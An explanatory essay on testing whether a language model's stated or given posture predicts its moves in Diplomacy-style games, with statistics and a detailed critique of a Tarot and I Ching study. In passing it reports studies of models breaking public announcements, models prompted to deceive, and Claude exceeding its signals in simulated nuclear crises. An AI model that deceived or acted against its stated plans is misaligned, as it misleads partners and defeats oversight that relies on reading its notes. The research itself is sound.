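# Does a language model's posture predict its moves in a game? How to test it and what studies have found

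## What a posture is and what it means for a move to follow it

A posture is a short label for a general course of action, such as "advance", "hold", "retreat" or "ally". Language models that play strategy games often receive a posture, or have to write one, before they play. People who build or oversee these systems have some reason to hope that the moves follow the posture, since a posture is much easier to read than a page of orders. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the test compares.

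For example, a language model might play France in Diplomacy, a board game of war and negotiation among seven European powers. It has armies in Paris and Marseilles, both next to a German army in Burgundy. The prompt contains the line "Recommended posture: retreat". The model first writes in a private note that it will be cautious this turn. It then tells Germany that the army in Paris will stay where it is. Finally, it orders the army in Paris to attack Burgundy and the army in Marseilles to support the attack.

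"Retreat" is the given posture, which the prompt supplies to the model as an instruction or as advice. "Cautious" is the stated posture, which the model writes down before it moves. The message to Germany is an announcement, a statement of intended action that other players can read. The two orders together are the move. The move conflicts with all three, but each conflict means something different. Ignoring a recommendation deceives nobody. The model may have broken its word to Germany on purpose, and benefited from doing so. The conflict between the private note and the attack is odder, because the note could not have been meant to fool a rival. That conflict would most trouble someone who hoped to supervise the model by reading its notes.

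Few experiments collect all of this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *When Agents Lie*. In every round, their models wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose one, so the researchers could check whether a model that broke its announcement had already planned to. They caution that the plan is also text the model generated, and it may not reflect the process that produced the move. The same caution applies to any stated posture.

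### Prediction, agreement and cause

Saying that a move follows a posture can mean three things. The first is association, which means that the mix of moves differs from one posture to another, in any direction. If it does, the posture predicts the move, in that someone who knew the posture could guess the move better than someone who didn't. The second is agreement, which means that the move is the one the researcher assigned to that posture in advance. The third is cause, which means that the move would have been different if the posture had been different and everything else the same.

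Imagine four models, each with a single army. Each plays ten turns under "advance" and ten under "hold".

| Imagined model | Under "advance" | Under "hold" | Does the posture predict the move? | Turns in agreement | Does the posture change the move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 10 advances | 10 holds | Yes | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Does the opposite | 10 holds | 10 advances | Yes | 0 of 20 | Yes |
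| Always holds | 10 holds | 10 holds | No | 10 of 20 | No |
| Ignores an adviser who reads the same board and reaches the same view | 10 advances | 10 holds | Yes | 20 of 20 | No |

The contrary model's posture perfectly predicts its moves, but the moves never follow the posture. The model that always holds agrees with its posture half the time, but only because it would have held anyway. So an agreement rate means little unless we know how often the model makes the same move under other postures, or under none.

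The last model's counts are identical to those of the obedient model, so the counts can't distinguish the two. An experiment in which the researcher sets the posture without regard to the board and checks whether the move changes would distinguish them. The same problem applies to every stated posture. A model that reads the board, writes "hold" and then holds has probably based both the word and the move on the same reading, so we would expect a strong association whether or not the word affected the move.

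Prediction and agreement differ in real data too. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) had copies of one model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. It measured how much a player's message reduced uncertainty about its next action, on a scale where one bit settles a two-way choice. The figure was 0.02 bits for players prompted to deceive and roughly 0.5 for the others. The deceptive players scored low because they mostly sent the same reassurance whatever they were about to do. The score doesn't measure lying, though the paper comes close to reading it that way. A player who promised cooperation before every defection, and threatened defection before every act of cooperation, would lie every time and score high.

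A test for association also needs postures, or announcements, that vary. In a bill-splitting game that Shi and colleagues ran, five copies of the model Llama-4-Maverick kept announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, breaking their announcements in 98.4 percent of trials. Anyone who had watched a few rounds could have predicted the order, but a test for association would find little, because nearly all the cases share one announcement and one action and there are almost no others to compare them with.

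A posture can also change a move in a way that a coarse comparison misses. For instance, the model might send an army to a different province while the researcher records only that the army moved. Something like this may have happened in a study of a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) found that recommended postures did not predict the kind of order, but the prompts containing them did change which orders the model picked.

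### How Diplomacy-style games work

Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy rules* (2008) divide the map of Europe into provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. A power that controls 18 of them wins. Each turn begins with negotiation, in which players may promise anything but don't have to keep their promises. Then every player secretly writes one order for each army and fleet, and all players reveal their orders together. Players can't react to a rival's orders within the turn, so they care a lot about what rivals announce and can easily break their own announcements.

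A unit can hold (stay in place), move to an adjacent province, or support another unit, which adds one to that unit's strength but means the supporting unit can't move. Fleets can also convoy armies across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and a province has room for only one unit. A lone army therefore can't push out another that stays put, so in the French example the unit in Marseilles has to support the attack. If two equally strong units try to enter the same province, both stay where they were, which players call a bounce. The only random part of the rules is the draw for countries at the start. The same orders on the same board always give the same result, so if play differs between two runs, a researcher can look to the players for the reason.

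These rules make it hard to say which orders a posture calls for. The game has no order named "attack"; a unit attacks by moving into an occupied province. It has no ordinary order named "retreat" either, because the rulebook uses that word for what a defeated unit does in a separate phase, after the players have resolved their orders. A model following the posture "retreat" would order a unit to move to a province further back, and a researcher who counts all moves together would not distinguish that withdrawal from an invasion. A support order can help either an attack or a defense. A power with five units also submits five orders, so it can hold with three units and advance with two, and no single word describes that combination.

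An army that tries to advance and bounces ends the turn in the same place as an army that held, so to learn what the model chose, one has to look at the orders it submitted rather than the board afterwards.

### Why a move may not match

A model that announces one action and takes another may be bluffing, but bluffing can't readily explain a departure from a posture the model was given and no rival has seen. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, where each turn they declared a public signal and chose a private action. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals at low stakes but exceeded them once the crisis turned nuclear. Its opponent GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", while Payne, relying on Claude's written reasoning, calls it a deliberate strategy. The signals and actions alone would fit either explanation.

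A model may break its announcement because hearing what everyone else intends gives it good reason to reconsider. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or all lose, Shi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 broke its announcement, it had already planned privately to do so in only 4.5 percent of cases. In the rest, it seems to have changed its mind, although the data cannot show whether it had good reason to.

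The model may also fail to act on its own view. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests that some failures of agents navigating simple grid worlds arise in turning available information into a decision. A cruder failure is to mistake what an option means. *From Apology to Action* (2026) records an exchange in a cooperation game in which Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A was defection. A reader who took the word "cooperation" at face value would mistake this confusion about labels for a broken promise.

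Sometimes the game's rules cause the mismatch. Tirapongprasert and colleagues built a "trembling hand" into their game, which flipped one intended action in ten. Payne included rare accidents that replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. In one game, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear campaign, rated 725 on the escalation scale, and chose it, but the accident rule raised the action to 1000, all-out nuclear war. If the log recorded only the signal and the outcome, the model would wrongly appear to have departed from its signal.

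The same problem occurs less visibly in Diplomacy. Under the official rules, a unit with an illegal order, or with none, holds. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary chat models play the game. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders. The software asked the model to try again and, if that failed, substituted a hold. A failed attempt to advance can therefore be recorded as a hold and mistaken for caution. Deciding what a message promised can also introduce errors, whether a person or a model does it. When Duffy and colleagues had three language-model judges label the same 50 messages, the judges agreed 84 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.5.

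Even a mismatch that survives all these checks need not be a fault if the posture was advice rather than an instruction. If the person in charge instructs the model to hold and it attacks, it has failed to comply, however well the attack goes. But a competent player weighs advice against the position and drops it if another move looks better, especially when the adviser has not seen the board. Chan's recommended postures came from Tarot cards, which have no bearing on the position, so a model that declined to follow them was arguably playing properly. A plain agreement rate therefore suits instructions, while for advice it is more useful to measure influence, meaning whether the advice changed the move at all.

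Forceful prompts can change how a model plays. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts in stages to demand attack, ending with the claim that holding meant a zero percent win rate. The share of hold orders from Mistral-Small fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. Those prompts also contained arguments and examples of good orders, so the drop does not show how much a command alone would change play.

### Variation between runs, and what a p-value means

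A language model given the same prompt twice may give different orders. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how this happens. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model computes the next token from text that includes the one just drawn, so a small early difference can grow into a different order. Orders can also vary because of the numerical details of the computers that serve the model, a change in the memory or history included in the prompt, or the program that reads an order out of the reply.

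This variation between runs matters most when a decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the purely numerical part of it and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Random sampling also causes more disagreement when the probabilities are less extreme. If a model holds with probability 0.95 in some position, about 10 percent of pairs of runs will give different answers. If the probability is 0.6, the figure is 48 percent. This rate of disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt is the noise floor. A different order after a change of posture is evidence that the posture had an effect only if orders differ more often than the noise floor.

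That is why the tests need many turns and some way of judging the totals. A contingency table is a table of counts, here with postures as rows and kinds of move as columns. Suppose a model advances on 11 of 20 turns under "advance" and on 8 of 20 under "hold". To see whether chance could explain the difference, we can write the posture of each of the 40 turns on a slip of paper, shuffle the slips, deal them back out to the turns and count again. Shuffling breaks any real connection between posture and move, so any difference that remains is due to chance. About 53 percent of shuffles would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. This proportion, 0.53, is the p-value, the probability of a table at least this uneven if posture and move were unrelated. If the counts had been 16 of 20 and 5 of 20, only about one shuffle in 800 would have produced a difference that large, and chance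 would be a poor explanation. The chi-squared test uses a formula instead of shuffling and leads to a similar conclusion.

A p-value of 0.53 does not mean there is a 53 percent chance that the posture is irrelevant. A large p-value also does not show that there is no association, because a test on 40 turns could easily miss a modest one. A small p-value does not show that the model followed its posture, because the model that always does the opposite would produce a p-value just as small as the model that always follows it.

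## The Diplomacy experiment in which recommended postures did not predict orders

In the Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, one of the seven states received three Tarot cards before every turn, each labeled with a posture, but the postures did not predict the state's orders. Chan first reported this in May 2026 in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Modulate LLM Risk Aversion in Multi-Agent Strategic Settings*. The June revision, retitled *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, added 20 games and a test on fixed positions, and withdrew part of the original explanation.

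The map shows China in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) and has 46 territories, 27 of them supply centers. Orders and combat work as in ordinary Diplomacy. A state wins by holding 15 supply centers, or by holding the most after 20 rounds. Seven separate instances of Claude Opus 4.6 played the seven states, each with a persona based on historical and philosophical texts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the model to February 2026.

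Chan varied the prompt of only one state, Han, the smallest and weakest, which never won a game. In 10 games Han received a Tarot spread each round. In 10 others it received a passage from the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and in 10 more an I Ching passage with its words shuffled. In the 11 control games it received a few general questions about strategy. Chan chose divination because the model has to interpret it, whereas it could simply obey a persona such as "be cooperative". After each game the model playing Han wrote down lessons, which the software added to Han's later games under the same condition.

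### The Tarot prompt

Chan prints the first-round prompt from one Tarot game. The "Situation" card was the reversed Three of Swords, with a short description about recovering from betrayal and the posture "retreat". The "Hidden Influence" card was the Ace of Pentacles, which stood for a new material opportunity and had the posture "hold". The "Recommended Posture" card was the Four of Cups, which stood for dissatisfaction and second thoughts and had the posture "observe".

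Han was then instructed to interpret the spread in light of the board before giving any orders. It had to write how the Situation card reflected its position, what influence it might be overlooking, and how the Recommended Posture guided its orders that round. Then it had to base its orders on that interpretation.

The recommendation was somewhere between advice and an instruction, since Han had to address it but could decide what to do with it. Following the cards would also have been bad play in this position. Han's army in Zheng was next to three empty supply centers, which a Diplomacy player would normally hurry to occupy, while "retreat", "hold" and "observe" all suggest not advancing. It is also unclear what order "observe" would have meant, since Han could only hold, move or support.

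### The two tests

For the Tarot games, Chan compared the dominant posture of each spread with the kind of order Han gave. The six postures were advance, hold, retreat, ally, transform and observe. The four kinds of order were holds, moves, support for Han's own units, and support for another state's unit. A table of postures against orders has 15 degrees of freedom, which is the number of cells that can vary once the row and column totals are known. A chi-squared test on the 299 orders found no sign of an association between posture and order (p = 0.69).

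Han's written reasoning named the cards in 81.6 percent of cases, so Han had not simply skipped them. This shows little more than attention, because reasoning that names a card only to dismiss it counts the same as reasoning that builds a plan on it.

The I Ching games gave a similar result. The book describes 64 hexagrams, figures made of six broken or unbroken lines, and attaches a judgment and a commentary to each. In one game, Han drew Hexagram 6, "Conflict", whose judgment advised stopping halfway and taking no risks. These prompts contained no posture labels, so Chan sorted the hexagrams by their main theme (advance, retreat, wait or cooperate) and compared the themes with the same four kinds of order. With 214 orders and 9 degrees of freedom, the test gave p = 0.95. A narrower comparison of the "advance" hexagrams with all the rest gave an odds ratio of 1.40, where 1 would mean no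 difference, but the p-value was 0.34, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Han cited the hexagram in its reasoning for 131 of 170 orders, or 77 percent (the May version gave 83.3 percent). Chan counts these citations among 170 orders "with hexagram data" but runs the test on 214 and does not account for the other 44. The published percentages of holds, moves and supports in the I Ching games fit a total of 214 but not 170, so the test probably covered every order Han gave in those games. It is then unclear how an order without hexagram data could have a hexagram theme.

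A strength of both tests is that the draw, unlike an adviser's recommendation, did not depend on the board. An association would therefore have been good evidence that the postures changed the orders. The lack of an association is harder to interpret, partly because the test treats the 299 orders as independent, although many came from the same game and some from the same spread.

### Which postures the test used

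Chan concludes that Han did not follow the cards' recommendations, but the dominant posture combines all three cards, and only one of them was a recommendation. Suppose the Situation and Hidden Influence cards both carried "retreat" and the Recommended Posture card carried "advance". Han might read this as advice to attack out of a bad position, and do so. The test would record the attack as a move under "retreat", even though Han followed the Recommended Posture card.

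Many spreads would have had no dominant posture. If the six postures were equally common in the deck, more than half of all spreads would contain three different ones, and a fairly lopsided deck would still produce plenty. The spread in the sample prompt has three different postures, and Chan does not say how the scoring treated such cases. A rule that broke ties in favor of the first card would classify the sample as "retreat", and a rule that favored the last would classify it as "observe". Under either rule, some rows of the table would mix orders that Han gave under quite different advice, which would tend to hide any association between posture and orders.

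The table's columns count both advances and withdrawals as moves, so the "advance" and "retreat" rows would look alike even if the orders followed every recommended posture. Both rows would still look very different from the "hold" row, so this can't explain the whole null result. But the table could detect whether orders followed a recommendation to move or hold much better than whether they moved in the recommended direction.

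Testing the Recommended Posture card alone would fit the prompt's question more closely, because that was the card Han had to relate to its orders. We can't infer the result of that test from the p-value of 0.69.

### Han's own interpretations

Han had to write how the recommendation guided its orders, so its answers to the prompt should have contained something close to a stated posture on every turn. Chan did not code those answers. The tests used labels attached to the cards and themes assigned to the hexagrams, which don't show how Han interpreted either.

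Chan nevertheless writes that Han did not follow its own "self-generated interpretation" either. Because of a change to the text files partway through, six of the ten I Ching games gave the model only the hexagram's number and lines, without its name, judgment or commentary. The model filled in the missing information from its training. Given only the number 18, for instance, it supplied the name "Gu/Decay" and a meaning.

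The test can't show whether a model's orders follow its own interpretation of a hexagram. If Chan has filed a hexagram under "advance", but Han reads it as a warning against overreaching and holds, the table records a hold under "advance" even though Han followed its own interpretation. With enough cases like this, a model could follow its interpretations every time and its orders would still show no association with the themes. The study therefore tests only the postures a model is given, not the ones it states.

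Someone could test them by reading Han's reasoning and coding the course of action it settled on. Outsiders can't easily do this yet, because Chan has published summary data and analysis scripts but is withholding the full transcripts and prompts pending planned creative works. Researchers could collect the material more directly in new games. Duffy and colleagues' software already prompts a model, after negotiations end, to write down its specific intentions for the turn, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out.

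### More holding, whatever the posture

The dominant posture did not predict Han's orders, but Han played quite differently in the Tarot games than in the control games.

| Share of Han's orders | Control | I Ching | Shuffled I Ching | Tarot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 44.3% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 61.2% |
| Move | 45.2% | 33.2% | 30.0% | 19.7% |
| Support its own unit | 6.6% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 17.1% |
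| Support another state's unit | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Han held far more often with the cards than in the control games and moved less than half as often. The difference also appeared when Chan compared whole games instead of single orders (p = 0.008 for holds and p = 0.0008 for moves).

This is consistent with the posture test, because that test compares Tarot rounds with each other, while the hold rates compare Tarot games with games that had no cards. Suppose Han held 61 times in 100 under both "advance" and "retreat". Knowing the posture would not help predict the order, but the cards might still have made Han more cautious overall.

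Chan suggests that seeing defensive cards round after round gradually pushed Han toward defense. Of the 78 Tarot cards, 58 percent have postures that lean defensive. If three cards are drawn at random, more than nine spreads in ten will contain at least one of these. Han would rarely have seen a prompt without some caution in it, even in rounds where the dominant posture was "advance".

The explanation is less convincing because Han's hold rate also rose by about ten points in the shuffled games, slightly more than it did with readable I Ching text. A good part of the 17-point rise under Tarot might therefore come from something all the divination prompts share, or from the control prompt. The control prompt asked Han about the greatest threat it faced, which neighbors might attack or ally with it, and which territory to defend or capture. These questions may have encouraged Han to move.

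Han's shuffled prompts still carried some meaning, however. They included the hexagram's name, such as "Peace", and many also contained an intact judgment in Classical Chinese, which the model can read. The judgment stayed intact because the program shuffled words by splitting the text at spaces, and Classical Chinese has none. These games therefore can't show what a meaningless prompt would do.

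Han also faced different positions in the Tarot and control games. Qin, the strongest expansionist among the states, won five of the ten Tarot games but only one of the 11 control games, and a small state may have good reason to stay put when a strong one is growing. But Han's caution in the Tarot games does not seem to have depended much on how well it was doing. Holds and support for its own units together made up 78.3 percent of its orders both when it had at least its two starting supply centers and when it had fewer. In the control games, that share rose from 46.7 to 55.7 percent when Han was losing. If losing territory did not change how defensively Han played under Tarot, it is less surprising that it kept playing defensively after drawing a card labeled "advance".

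### The same positions without memory

For the June revision, Chan removed most of these complications with a test called a decision-isolation probe. The model gave orders for 40 fixed positions, with no memory of earlier games and no other players to respond to. Chan called the model 960 times, 24 times for each position, using the different prompts. Any difference in the prompts' effects then had to come from how the model responded to the text it was given.

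Chan measured a divergence in orders of 0.368 with the Tarot prompt and 0.329 with the I Ching prompt, against a noise floor of 0.294. The excess over the floor was statistically significant for Tarot (p = 0.021) but not for the I Ching (p = 0.60). Hold rates did not differ detectably between the prompts (p = 0.45), although the model wrote about a third more reasoning with either divination prompt.

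The Tarot prompt seems to change some of the model's orders modestly, but there is no sign that it makes the model more cautious in individual decisions. The extra holding in the full games probably came from something the probe left out, such as the lessons Han carried from game to game or the way the other six states played. Chan's idea that defensive cards have a cumulative effect on Han could still be right, but only if earlier cards influence later turns. The stored lessons might carry that influence.

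Chan changed position because of this result. In the May version, Chan argued that interpreting an oracle disrupts the model's habits each time it decides, citing among other evidence that the first game in a campaign, which Han played with an empty memory, already showed the same pattern as later games. Each condition had one campaign, so this evidence came from one game per condition. In June Chan wrote that the probe "does not support that reading" and described the effects as emergent, meaning that they need accumulated memory and seven interacting players to appear.

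Chan compared the orders given under different prompts but did not report, card by card, whether the orders matched the recommended postures. The Tarot prompt may therefore have moved orders toward the recommended posture, away from it, or in an unrelated direction. The probe is evidence that a prompt containing postures can affect which order a model picks, but it does not show that the postures themselves had the effect.

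Chan also finds it suggestive that a model trained in the West responded to Tarot but not to the I Ching, and proposes repeating the probe with Chinese models to see whether the pattern reverses. The evidence for a difference is weak so far, because one p-value below 0.05 and another above it do not show that the two prompts had different effects, and the two divergence figures differ by only 0.039.

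### Chan's caveats

Chan acknowledges that the two prompts differ in more than their cultural origin. The Tarot prompt attaches an explicit posture to every card, while the I Ching prompt gives abstract text to interpret. The instructions that follow also contain different questions. Any special effect of Tarot might therefore come from its more directive wording. Chan also did not control for length. Han's reasoning averaged 456 characters per order under Tarot and 309 in the control games, and the prompts themselves may have differed in length.

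A more serious problem for the hold rates is that each condition was a single campaign. Han's lessons from one Tarot game carried into the next, so an early conclusion that caution works could have shaped every later game. Ten such games are closer to one long trial than to ten independent ones, but the p-values for whole games treat them as independent. The link between Tarot and victories for Qin shows how much this can matter. Its p-value was 0.007 after six games and 0.091 after ten, and it returned to 0.006 only when Chan used games from one continuous campaign, without the memory resets that had interrupted the earlier ones. Chan offers this as a warning against treating results from small samples as final.

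Memory also affected play in the I Ching games. Chan ran ten extra games with the hexagrams but without the I Ching reflections between games, and ten with the reflections but without the hexagrams. Five of the games with only hexagrams and six of those with only reflections ended in stalemate, meaning that no supply center changed hands for three rounds in a row. None of the games with both, and none of the control games, ended that way. This would be hard to predict from the effect of either part alone. It suggests that a prompt's effect on play can depend heavily on what the model remembers, although each set of ten games was again a single campaign.

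Finally, every player was the same model, which Chan calls the priority limitation. Chan notes that Liu and colleagues found no effect of memory in 10 of 28 combinations of model and game, so another model might not show Han's pattern. Chan suggests using Duffy and colleagues' software for a replication. Until someone runs one, the null result describes only how Claude Opus 4.6 treated random advice while playing one weak state.

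### Promises of peace

Han kept 96 to 100 percent of its promises of peace to other states, whereas the recommended postures did not predict its orders. This apparent contrast might suggest that the model keeps commitments it makes itself but does not follow postures that come from outside.

The two results measure different things, though. The promise figure is a rate of agreement, and the card result is a test for association. Like the imagined model that always holds, a state that mostly stays at home will score well on agreement even if its promises have no effect on its orders, and under Tarot more than three quarters of Han's orders were holds or support for its own units. A promise to leave one neighbor alone is also easy to keep because it rules out only a few orders, whereas a card labeled "advance" calls for something Han seldom did. To tell whether the promises restrained Han,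 one would need to know how often it attacked neighbors to whom it had promised nothing.

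## Recording postures and moves so that they can be compared

Chan's tests relied on labels attached to cards because nobody had coded the course of action Han itself chose. A researcher who plans ahead can have the model write its posture in a form a program can read. The form matters because a poor recording method can make the model's words and moves seem to differ when they hardly do.

### A mismatch that came from the parser

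In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play simulated Texas Hold'em and compared the decisions they stated with the actions they took. One prompt told the model to think step by step, write its conclusion on a separate line such as "DECISION: call", and then submit its action. Wang used two programs to extract the conclusion. One read the decision line, and the other searched the reply for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last match.

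| Model | Mismatch, phrase search | Replies the search could read | Mismatch, decision line | Replies with a readable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search fails because a model mentions several actions as it reasons. If a model writes "I should raise, though against a tighter opponent it would be best to call", and then raises, the search records "call" and reports a mismatch. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the search found only three conclusions for that model.

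The parse rates matter as much as the mismatch rates. DeepSeek's 1.4 percent mismatch rate leaves out more than a third of its replies, which ended before the decision line, and we don't know whether those would have matched. The comparison between parsers is cleanest for Flash-Lite, where both figures are consistent with the same 441 decisions. Haiku's decision-line figure seems to come from a separate run with a longer prompt, which may explain some of its drop. But Flash-Lite's rate fell almost as far with the prompt unchanged, so the change of parser is probably the main reason in both cases.

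A posture may predict a move less well than these low rates suggest, because "hold" or "advance" leaves many moves open, whereas "call" names the action itself. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) similarly found that when a language model's plan for an auction named a dollar amount, the correlation between that amount and the model's bid was 0.97 to 0.99. Models seem to follow specific statements closely, so if a vague posture fails to predict a move, its vagueness may be the reason.

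Wang also checked whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning before it. The model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance it would need for a call to break even), a rule supplied by the prompt, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

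Haiku's decision differed 731 times from the one Wang's reference calculation recommended, and 653 of those replies contained all four lines. In 218 of those 653, about a third, Haiku misapplied the rule to reasonable estimates. The others involved poor estimates or close decisions. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8.4 percent of its errors.

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5 percent erred toward caution. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would err both ways. That holds only if the rule called for folding fairly often, because when the rule requires a raise, every possible mistake is a cautious one. A follow-up test provides better evidence of hedging, because an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. But the instruction told the model to raise with weak-looking hands, so it may have encouraged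 raising as well as discouraged hedging.

A model's moves can match its stated posture on every turn even if it reached that posture by bad reasoning. Researchers can't detect this from a log of only the posture and the move, so it's worth keeping the full reply. If the model is supposed to apply a rule, it should also list the rule's inputs, each on its own line.

### Choosing the postures and placing the field

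The list of postures should be short, and each posture should imply some orders and rule out others. "Advance", "hold", "retreat" and "ally" can do this in a Diplomacy-style game. Chan's cards also used "observe" and "transform", which have no obvious matching order. A player can observe the board while giving any order, and "transform" doesn't specify what should change.

A researcher could decide that "observe" means holding and "transform" means moving, but someone else could reasonably decide otherwise. With four kinds of order, there are 16 ways to assign one to each word, so anyone who chose after looking at the data would have 16 chances to find agreement. The two words therefore don't belong in an agreement rate, but they can still go into a test of association, which needs no assigned orders.

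The model should write its posture in a fixed field, such as "POSTURE: hold", after reasoning freely and before giving its orders. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that ordinary language models, which write from left to right, lose accuracy when they have to answer before reasoning. If they reason first, a fixed format seems to do little harm. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six models did at least as well on a letter puzzle when they answered in JSON, a standard format with named fields, as when they answered in plain text.

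Placing the posture field before the orders doesn't ensure that the posture influences them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In all but one of 753 decisions, its preferred direction had settled before it committed to one in writing, typically 523 tokens earlier. A posture written after the reasoning may likewise reflect a decision the model has already made. Moving the posture field to the top of the visible reply won't help if the model reasons in a separate field beforehand.

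### One call or two

If the model writes its posture and then its orders in one call, the written posture can influence the orders. To prevent this, the researcher shows the model the same board in two separate conversations and asks for the posture in one and the orders in the other.

Models tend to stick to what they have written when they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, received advice and could then revise its answers. It changed 13.1 percent of its answers when the earlier answer was visible and 32.5 percent when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". A model that can see its stated posture may likewise be less likely to give orders that contradict it.

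Asking a model for its posture after it has moved is no use, because its answer would probably be an explanation fitted to the move. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten, since the text contained no choice for them to recall. Once a model's choice was in the conversation, its later preference matched that choice about 99 percent of the time, and its explanations fitted the choice too.

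Studies of beliefs have already used separate calls to ask for beliefs and actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) collected the two in separate contexts from the same input. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also left the available actions and payoffs out of the belief question, which it asked five times, and averaged the answers. Answers such as "hold" and "advance" can't be averaged, but a researcher can record how often the model gives each one. If it answers "hold" three times and "advance" twice, a mismatch between its move and any one answer means little.

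Researchers can also ask a model for its posture in one call and paste the answer into the next. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tried this in a game where one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The models first predicted how traits such as age would affect the amount sent. When the researchers put those predictions into the game prompt, only some models behaved more consistently with them. Substituting the researchers' own predictions tended to reduce consistency.

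For most purposes, I would use a single call for the main run and separate calls for a sample of the same positions. If the posture and orders agree much more in the single call, writing the posture has probably made the orders more consistent with it. A further sample with no posture field would show whether asking for a posture changes how the model plays.

### Deciding which orders follow a posture

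The researcher should write down which orders count as following each posture before seeing any data. One workable mapping for a Diplomacy-style game is:

| Order | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Support or convoy for another power's unit | Ally |
| Support or convoy for the player's own unit | The same as that unit's order |
| Hold | Hold |
| Move into a province with a rival unit in it, or into a supply center the player doesn't own | Advance |
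| Any other move | Advance if it brings the unit closer to the nearest rival unit, retreat if it takes it farther away, otherwise unclear |

In the earlier example, France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and Germany has an army in Burgundy. The attack from Paris and the support from Marseilles are both advances. If the army in Paris moves to Brest instead, that is a retreat, because it gets out of the German army's reach. A move to Picardy is unclear, because Picardy also borders Burgundy. If the army in Marseilles moves to Spain, a supply center that France does not yet own, it moves away from the Germans but also gains territory. The table counts this as an advance, though a researcher could defend the opposite choice if they made it before seeing the results.

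Most of the possible moves in the opening position of Chan's game were such cases. Han's prompt listed nine possible moves for its two armies, and none attacked a rival unit. Three entered empty supply centers and would count as advances. The other six led into empty corridors or Han's own centers, so their codes would depend on distances across the map. Duffy and colleagues' software already computes the shortest paths from each unit to nearby enemies and supply centers, so coding these moves would be fairly easy to automate.

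A record of an "ally" posture needs to name the partner, because supporting Germany doesn't match a posture of allying with Italy. A player can also cooperate by sending friendly messages and not attacking its partner, so comparing postures with orders alone will miss some cooperation.

A unit also can't follow a posture if it has no suitable legal order. For example, an army can't retreat if it can't move to a province farther from the enemy, so staying put shouldn't count as disobedience. The log should therefore include every unit's legal orders, and the agreement rate should cover only units that could have followed the posture.

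### When one unit attacks and another holds

Mixed turns are common in Diplomacy. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes two GPT-5.4 turns labeled "DEFEND". In the first, all three units moved, two in failed attacks. In the second, an army in Galicia attacked Rumania with support from Budapest, while an army and a fleet held. The paper summarizes this second turn as "Four hold/support orders", although one of the four was an attack.

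Under the mapping above, that turn contains two advances and two holds, so half of its orders follow a defensive posture. If a single advance is enough to classify the whole turn as an advance, the turn doesn't match the posture. Under a majority rule, it is a tie. The attack could also be called defensive, since GPT-5.4 was trying to retake Rumania, which it had recently lost. A researcher who chose among these readings after seeing the moves could report almost any result.

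The safest approach is to code every order separately and use the share of orders that follow the posture as the main score. If France attacks from Paris and holds in Marseilles under "advance", it scores one half. Researchers can still compute a verdict for the whole turn from the separate orders, whereas recording only the verdict would lose the orders. The statistical test has to allow for orders in the same turn depending on each other. Budapest's support, for example, made sense only because Galicia attacked.

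The model can also write a posture for each unit. This avoids mixed turns, but it is close to asking for the orders twice, so close agreement would be less informative.

### Names and listing order

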